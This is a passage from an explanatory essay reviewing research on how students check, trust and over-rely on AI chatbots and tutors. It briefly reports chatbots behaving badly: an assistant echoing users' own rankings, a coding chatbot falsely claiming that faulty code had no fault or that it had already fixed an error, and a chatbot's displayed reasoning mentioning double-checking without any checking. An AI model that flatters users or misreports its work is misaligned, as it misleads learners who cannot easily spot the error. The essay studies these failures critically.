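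AI literacy can also help by improving the answers people get. In *The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy*, Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene (2026) had 60 people rank items by their usefulness for survival, first alone and then with an AI assistant. People whose initial rankings were worse got worse advice, because the AI tended to echo their rankings. Training in how to write prompts reduced the echoing but did not eliminate it. The applicant could apply this by asking "When is the deadline?" instead of "The deadline is 15 March, isn't it?" She would still need a source to check the answer.

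### When early successes mislead

Users learn about a particular tool by using it, and they can draw the wrong lesson from a run of good answers. Consider again the user whose one-minute check finds 80% of errors, each of which would otherwise take up an hour of her time. By the simple rule, checking is worthwhile as long as she thinks more than one answer in 48 is wrong.

Suppose she starts with the correct belief that 5% of answers are wrong, and gives that belief as much weight as if she had already seen 20 answers, one of them wrong. She checks every answer and counts it as right if she finds no error. After 28 answers without a detected error, she has one error in 48 on her mental record, so she stops checking. The chance of such a run is

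$$(1 - 0.05 \times 0.8)^{28} \approx 0.32$$

About a third of users like her would therefore stop checking after their first 28 answers, though the chatbot is exactly as unreliable as they first thought. From then on, 5% of the answers they use are wrong instead of 1%, and they see too few of the errors to notice the problem. These users drew a sensible conclusion from a lucky run of early answers, so the example doesn't depend on laziness or a bias towards machines.

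Real users may learn faster or slower than this, but there is some sign of the same process. Haritz and colleagues describe research in which people with moderate knowledge of AI had the best-calibrated trust, while very frequent users tended to over-rely on it. They suggest that frequent users use AI a lot without learning how it fails.

In some experiments, the AI's first answers are correct by design. The radiologists saw ten correct suggestions before any wrong ones, and Chen and colleagues made the first five labels correct in every round so that participants wouldn't lose confidence in the AI. Neither experiment included a group that saw an error early, so it is unclear how much of the over-reliance came from the early correct answers. An experiment that varied only the order of right and wrong answers would measure this.

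A good track record is also evidence only about the kind of question that produced it. If the chatbot has correctly answered the friend's questions about fees and campus events all year, he has hardly any evidence about its accuracy on deadlines, and the applicant shouldn't take his word that the date is safe to rely on.

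## How do students trust and check AI in class?

Suppose the applicant gets her place and takes a statistics course. She reads that a study has a p-value of 0.03 and asks a chatbot what that means. It replies that there is only a 3% chance that the effect isn't real. This is a common misunderstanding. A p-value of 0.03 means that if there were no effect, results at least this extreme would still turn up 3% of the time. To spot the mistake, she would need to already know what she was asking about.

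### Why learners are the hard case

A student can check a date the chatbot gives, such as 15 March, against an admissions notice without knowing anything about admissions. To check its explanation of p-values, she has to understand a textbook's explanation well enough to see whether the two conflict. Like other novices, she takes longer to check than an expert and is less likely to find an error. An error she misses may also do more harm than it seems to, because she may carry the wrong idea into later problems and use it to judge the chatbot's next answers.

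*Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?* (2025) examines AI feedback on statistics exams. It distinguishes errors that students can easily spot, such as a mistranslated word, from wrong explanations that sound convincing. Sorting out a mistranslated word wastes time but may strengthen learning, whereas a convincing wrong explanation can teach students a wrong concept without their noticing. In eight cases, the feedback confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't.

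Programming students can check a chatbot's code by running it, but beginners may not understand the result. *How Do Programming Students Use Generative AI?* (2025) describes a student whose chatbot failed several times to fix the faulty code in an exercise, then claimed that the code had no fault and that the exercise therefore had no solution. Another student had an error message they couldn't understand and a chatbot that said it had already fixed the error. *Investigating Student Interaction Patterns with Large Language Model-Powered Course Assistants* (2025) argues that errors are especially hard to detect for students who are already confused, and that a standing disclaimer probably does little to help them.

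Factual errors in AI tutoring can be rare. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports a trial in UK classrooms in which tutors reviewed messages that Google's LearnLM had drafted for pupils. The tutors flagged factual errors in five of 3,617 drafts. One draft gave the highest common factor of 6 and 9 as 2, and the tutor corrected the digit before sending it, a check that students don't have when they use a chatbot alone.

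### A statistics chatbot with planted errors

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?*, tested how well learners catch errors by themselves. They built a chatbot for introductory statistics in a learning environment like that of an online course provider. The chatbot made factual errors that the researchers wrote in advance to fit the topic each person was learning. The 177 participants, who included college students and adult learners, worked through practice problems and could use the chatbot, an online textbook and web search as they liked. They could report a problem with a button under every reply, and the researchers offered a small bonus for doing so.

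Learners had only about a 15% chance of successfully reporting a chatbot's error, according to Stevens News' *Can Generative Chatbots that Err be Trusted Teachers?* (2025), an account from Li's university. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, while those whose chatbot made no errors got 60% to 66% of the same problems right.

Some learners may have noticed an error without reporting it, but judging by the scores, no more than about half noticed. This upper limit assumes that learners who noticed did as well as the group without errors, and that the rest got every affected problem wrong. If some of the misled learners got problems right anyway, the share who noticed must be smaller.

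The comparison was quasi-experimental, without full random assignment, so part of the gap may reflect differences between the groups. Learners also had the chatbot available while they worked, so their low scores may partly reflect wrong answers they used on the spot, and don't show how long any wrong ideas lasted. Li and colleagues also found that undetected errors lowered learners' self-efficacy, their belief in their own ability to succeed. A learner who can't make a wrong explanation work may conclude that she is bad at statistics.

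Some participants said they checked an answer only if it conflicted with what they already knew. An admissions officer can use that strategy for deadlines, but it fails for a beginner. If she has no idea what a p-value is, no explanation of it will conflict with what she knows. Stevens News reports that others thought the chatbot knew better than they did, especially when the topic was new to them. Participants with less trust in the chatbot correctly reported its errors more often.

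The errors affected some people more than others. Non-native English speakers and people with less chatbot experience were less likely to report errors. Women and people with less prior knowledge of statistics had larger drops in their practice scores. The group that reports fewer errors isn't necessarily the one whose work suffers most.

Li suggests that instructors might keep chatbots out of the first lessons on a concept and introduce them later, such as when students are revising for a test. This fits the finding about prior knowledge, though the experiment didn't compare early with late use. Delaying chatbots would also leave students without them when they may have the most questions.

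### Shorter answers and constant doubt

In their follow-up, *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, Li, Song and colleagues (2026) tested two possible remedies. One version of the chatbot was less wordy, and another expressed uncertainty in every answer.

Learners with the less wordy chatbot were better at detecting errors involving a logical fallacy. A gap in an argument is probably easier to see when less text surrounds it, and a learner can notice it without knowing the subject. But shorter answers did not make people consult other resources more, so they offer less protection against a coherent but false explanation, like the one about p-values.

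Learners adopted fewer wrong answers from the chatbot that always expressed uncertainty, but the effects on their learning were mixed. Li and colleagues conclude that designers need to make its expressions of uncertainty more credible and keep students engaged in learning when they stop using the chatbot. A student who rejects a wrong explanation of p-values still has to find a correct one to benefit.

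### When right answers don't help

*Do Students Rely on AI?* (Zheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025), a field study, seems to show the opposite. It analysed 315 conversations in which 182 students at a US university used ChatGPT-4 on quiz problems in autumn 2023. The students were in a programme where they normally studied with peers, and the researchers replaced those peers with ChatGPT for the first 30 minutes of some sessions.

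A language model, GPT-4o, judged whether ChatGPT's answers were right, whether they addressed the student's question and whether the student followed them. Teaching assistants graded the final answers. The published counts give these totals:

| ChatGPT's answer | Conversations | Student followed it | Student's final answer was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right and relevant | 212 | 131 (62%) | 100 (47%) |
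| Right but irrelevant | 47 | 2 (4%) | 7 (15%) |
| Wrong | 56 | 30 (54%) | 26 (46%) |

Zheng and colleagues conclude that students did not generally over-rely on ChatGPT. Students ignored right and relevant advice and got the problem wrong in 46 conversations, but followed wrong advice and got it wrong in only 13. However, ChatGPT was right and relevant nearly four times as often as it was wrong, so students had far more chances to ignore good advice. As a share of the chances for each, the two failures were about equally common (22% and 23%). Students also followed wrong answers almost as often as right ones, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

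In the most common failure, which occurred in 66 conversations, students followed correct and relevant advice but still got the problem wrong. In one example, ChatGPT correctly gave the change in entropy as heat divided by temperature. One student divided 100 by 293 and got the problem right, while another divided by 20, apparently because they had left the temperature in degrees Celsius. The student needed to know that the temperature must be in kelvin, which the formula didn't specify.

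Students who followed correct, relevant advice solved 50% of the problems, and those who ignored it solved 43%. This difference could be due to chance, so ignoring good advice may have made little difference to their results. Other students got little help from ChatGPT because of how they asked. One asked whether "this" could be solved with a particular rule but didn't include the problem.

The labels are a weak point. GPT-4o marked a conversation as wrong if any of ChatGPT's answers in it was wrong, so a student may have followed a later, correct answer. That could explain why 17 of the 30 students labelled as following wrong advice got the problem right. It is also unclear what counts as following a formula. The researchers class the student who divided by 20 as having followed ChatGPT's advice, but write in their explanation of the example that the student did not. They report over 85%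 agreement between GPT-4o and human labels, but experts had labelled only 30 conversations, and some of those served as examples for GPT-4o.

### Why the two studies look so different

In the statistics experiment, wrong answers roughly halved learners' scores. In the quiz sessions, students did equally well whether ChatGPT was right and relevant or wrong. Several differences in design help to explain this:

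| | Statistics experiment | Quiz sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Source of errors | Planted by the researchers | ChatGPT's own |
| Who decided what was wrong | The researchers, in advance | A language model, afterwards |
| Main measure of checking | Errors reported | None |
| Main measure of reliance | Scores with and without errors | Whether students followed each answer |
| Comparison group without errors | Yes | No |

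The errors that Li and colleagues wrote were about concepts learners needed for the practice problems, so a learner who believed one was likely to get those problems wrong. In the quiz sessions, ChatGPT's errors could concern a side question or a step that the student later corrected. ChatGPT may also have made more mistakes on problems that were harder or easier than the rest, and without a comparison group, researchers can't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of ChatGPT's advice.

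The quiz sessions also came early, when students had little experience with ChatGPT. They had only half an hour and had just lost their usual study partners. Nearly half the students (87 of 182) used ChatGPT for one problem and then stopped. Zheng and colleagues suggest that a bad first experience discouraged some of them, while others may have known enough to manage alone.

The results therefore conflict less than they seem to. The experiment measures how much harm an error does when it concerns the concept a learner is studying, but not how often learners encounter such errors. The quiz sessions suggest that when most answers are right, much of the difficulty is in asking for the right thing and applying the answer. At the error rate in the UK trial, 30 pupils who each received 100 messages would encounter about four factual errors in total. If they were no better at reporting errors than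 the statistics learners, they would report fewer than one of the four.

### Students who know they are judging

Students can do much better when asked directly whether an answer is right. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) gave 38 engineering students four physics problems with solutions by GPT-5.1, a 2025 model. Two solutions were right and two were wrong. All the students had taken or were taking a relevant course, and they were told not to use AI.

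Students accepted 7.9% of the wrong solutions and rejected 21.1% of the right ones. Their sensitivity (*d′*), a measure of how well they told right from wrong solutions, was about 2.2 when calculated from these shares, compared with the 0.2 implied by the quiz sessions. The paper nevertheless concludes that engineering students "do not reliably detect" hallucinated solutions. In one place it says they were worse at rejecting wrong solutions than at accepting right ones, which is inconsistent with its own figures.

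These students knew that a solution might be wrong, had studied the subject, and only had to judge the solution. The statistics learners could report errors too, but they were also trying to learn the material and solve problems. The comparison suggests that both knowledge and attention matter, though it can't separate their effects.

Students who used AI more frequently tended to score lower (a correlation of −0.36), which the paper describes as worse detection of hallucinations. However, the score counted both accepting wrong solutions and rejecting right ones as mistakes, and 16 of the 22 mistakes were rejections of right solutions. Frequent users may have rejected more right solutions, so the result doesn't show that they were more easily fooled. The study used only four problems and 38 volunteers from one university, so it is weak evidence either way.

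### Disclaimers and disclosures in a Toronto course

*Disclosures & Disclaimers*, by Bo, Kumar and colleagues, tested two ways of making students more careful with an AI tutor in a database course at the University of Toronto in spring 2024. The 199 participants answered a difficult question alone, then could revise their answer with the tutor, which was based on GPT-4. For some students, the tutor ended each reply with a reminder to check its accuracy. Before using the tutor, some students read the full instructions the researchers had given the model, others read a short summary of its goals and limits, and the rest read an unrelated text.

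The tutor was bad at this question. After using it, students scored an average of 0.10 marks lower out of 1, but their confidence in their answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale. This happened even though they had been wary from the start, rating their trust in chatbots' accuracy at only 3.15 out of 7, and had worked out their own answer before using the tutor. Answering first was one of the forcing designs in the earlier meal experiment.

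Students who saw the reminder lost 0.05 marks, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't. The paper reports that the reminder improved performance, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06), and the two groups did not clearly differ in how many changes they made to their answers. Students with the reminder wrote longer messages (26 words on average, compared with 22), perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully. Since the tutor's advice on this question was mostly poor, the experiment can't show whether the reminder would also lead students to reject good advice.

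The disclosures did not improve scores. Students who had read the full instructions gained less confidence than those who had read the unrelated text, and they more often rephrased the question instead of copying it. The disclosures also raised students' ratings of the tutor's helpfulness before they used it, but these ratings then fell by 1.28 points, compared with 0.83 for students who had not read a disclosure.

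Many students didn't want to check the tutor's answers themselves and asked for citations, accuracy figures or a guarantee from the instructor. One wanted assurance that any mistakes copied from the tutor into an assignment would be "not on me". Bo and colleagues worry that students will rely too much on whatever a teacher approves. An instructor's approval is good evidence if the instructor has tested the tutor on the course's questions. In this course, instructors had approved the question, but the tutor gave many students poor explanations of it.

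### Thinking first, with a weaker model

A course can also change when students consult AI. Islam, Akgun and Billah (2026), in *Shaping Credibility Judgments in Human–GenAI Partnership via Weaker LLMs*, a different team from the one that built CoSLR, randomly assigned students in a data-visualisation course to three ways of using AI:

- The reflection-first group had to work out an approach before consulting it.
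- The verification group could consult it at any time but had to evaluate its output against course materials and justify what they used.
- The control group could use it freely.

Everyone used a small version of the Qwen model that ran on their own laptops. The researchers chose a weak model so that students would regularly encounter mistakes.

Among the 42 students who completed all three surveys, the AI's credibility score at the end of the course, adjusted for initial ratings, was 5.65 in the reflection-first group, 6.22 in the verification group and 6.60 in the control group. Only the difference between the reflection-first and control groups was statistically clear. Having to account for their use of AI may also have made students more sceptical, but the study was too small to tell.

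Islam and colleagues describe the lower ratings in their survey as a recalibration of students' judgements. The survey doesn't show that these ratings were more accurate, because the researchers did not compare them with how often the model was right. They also didn't record whether students checked its output. The score combined willingness to rely on AI with the perceived need to verify it, so it doesn't separate trust from scepticism.

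The study also doesn't show that weak models make better teaching tools, since no group used a strong one. Students, including some in the control group, said the model's mistakes had made them more careful. But one wrongly reasoned that if small models hallucinate, bigger ones must hallucinate even more. Larger models usually make fewer mistakes on the same questions, though the remaining ones may be harder to spot. A student who learns to look for a weak model's obvious errors may miss them.

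### Ten days with Copilot

Students who can test what an AI produces are more likely to learn where it fails. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (Shah, Porter and colleagues, 2025) followed 71 advanced computer science students who used GitHub Copilot, an AI programming assistant. The students first attended a lecture where the instructor explained how language models work and showed Copilot getting things both right and wrong. They then spent ten days using Copilot to add a feature to a program of about 23,500 lines.

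| Change in trust, as students reported it | Rose | Stayed the same | Fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the lecture | 49.3% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| After the project | 39.4% | 23.9% | 36.6% |

The average does not show this split. Agreement with "Overall, I trust GitHub Copilot" rose only slightly, from 2.96 out of 5 before the lecture to 3.08 after it and 3.15 after the project. The largest change was in students' belief that they knew how Copilot would behave, which rose from 2.59 to 3.58 after the lecture. That might help them decide when to check its output, but they may also have overestimated how well they could predict its behavior.

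Students whose trust rose after the project most often mentioned correct code, while those whose trust fell mentioned incorrect code and the need for a competent programmer. Of all the students, 37% said they had to do part of the work themselves because Copilot couldn't. One student had to find the right file after Copilot repeatedly failed to, even with the entire program as context.

These students seem to have adjusted their trust based on what they saw, as good calibration requires. But Shah and colleagues had no comparison group and did not measure whether the students accepted correct code and rejected faulty code. Coding tools have also improved a great deal since spring 2025, so students may now see fewer failures to learn from.

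### Relying on AI without trusting it

Students can also rely on AI when they trust a person more, because that person is unavailable or they are reluctant to ask. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight graduate students while the students compared explanations of electrical engineering written by people and by AI. The students trusted teaching assistants more than AI but said they often avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent or being a bother. They used AI even though they expected it to make mistakes, and one said that at two in the morning, "AI is my only option".

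Eight interviews can't show how common this is. The students also described how often they turned to AI, not whether they followed its wrong answers. One used it a lot because they could check it in private. This suggests that lowering students' trust in AI may not reduce their use of it, though such use isn't necessarily over-reliance. If embarrassment keeps them away from teaching assistants, an anonymous way to ask a person might reduce it more. Pal and colleagues also suggest that a chatbot could help students turn their confusion into a question for a teaching assistant.

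Another problem with measuring reliance by how often students use AI is that a survey could group together students who use it very differently. *Four Types of LLM Reliance and Their Predictors Among Undergraduate Writers* (Hossain, 2026) contrasts a student who uses AI to challenge claims in her own draft with one who builds a paper around AI output. Among 382 undergraduates, Hossain classed 34.3% as "strategic" users, who are deliberate and critical, and only 4.5% as "dependent". The strategic users scored lowest on the survey's writing outcomes. Hossain attributes this to the questions, which asked what students had achieved with AI and so gave low scores to those who deliberately limited its role.

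Trust and reliance were more closely linked when researchers observed how students responded to wrong advice, but only when trust was measured afterwards. In *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education*, 50 undergraduates solved 14 Python problems with a chatbot that gave deliberately bad advice on six of them. Students' general trust in AI beforehand did not clearly predict how much bad advice they followed. Those who followed more of it tended to report more trust in the chatbot afterwards (correlation 0.44) and more satisfaction with it (0.35).

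The paper suggests a "false-confidence loop", in which each accepted answer makes students more trusting and so less careful. A simpler explanation is that students who missed the errors thought the chatbot had helped them and rated it accordingly. Researchers would have to measure trust repeatedly during the task to distinguish the two. The sample was also too small to detect a modest effect of students' trust before the task. Under either explanation, students' satisfaction does not give teachers good evidence that a chatbot is helping them.

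Students had some sense of their own behaviour, as those who followed more bad advice also tended to say they had accepted too much (0.36). Students who rated their programming knowledge lower rejected more of the good advice, so weak knowledge may make students more likely to reject right answers as well as accept wrong ones.

### Children and hidden hallucinations

Younger students may mean something different by trust. In *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots* (Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues, 2026), 115 children and teenagers aged about 8 to 18 built their own chatbots. They wrote rules and chose how confident the bots should sound and how open about their limits. Middle-school students set confidence higher than high-school students did (2.62 against 2.29 on a three-point scale) and openness lower (2.28 against 2.59). The groups attended different programmes,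 so age may not be the reason.

Middle-school students built 34 hobby chatbots, ten of which were meant to give wrong or nonsensical answers. One student who had built a chatbot to be wrong called it "pretty trustworthy" because it did what it was meant to do. A teacher of the youngest group described children who said they couldn't trust a chatbot character because it had eaten everyone's picnic. If a survey asks children whether they trust a chatbot, some may therefore judge its loyalty or manners, and their answers would reveal little about whether they would check its facts.

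Ozturk and colleagues also made the children's chatbots hallucinate without telling the children. Whenever a separate model judged a child's instructions vague or inconsistent, the system replaced the chatbot's normal reply with a fluent but wrong one. This gave the children errors to find, but the researchers studied how children designed their chatbots rather than how many errors they caught.

The system deliberately inserted errors until a child's instructions were good enough. One middle-school student added a rule telling the chatbot to double-check its information and said that this "helped a lot", citing a line about double-checking in the chatbot's displayed reasoning. With an ordinary chatbot, though, a rule like that may change little, and a line about double-checking is not evidence that the chatbot checked anything.
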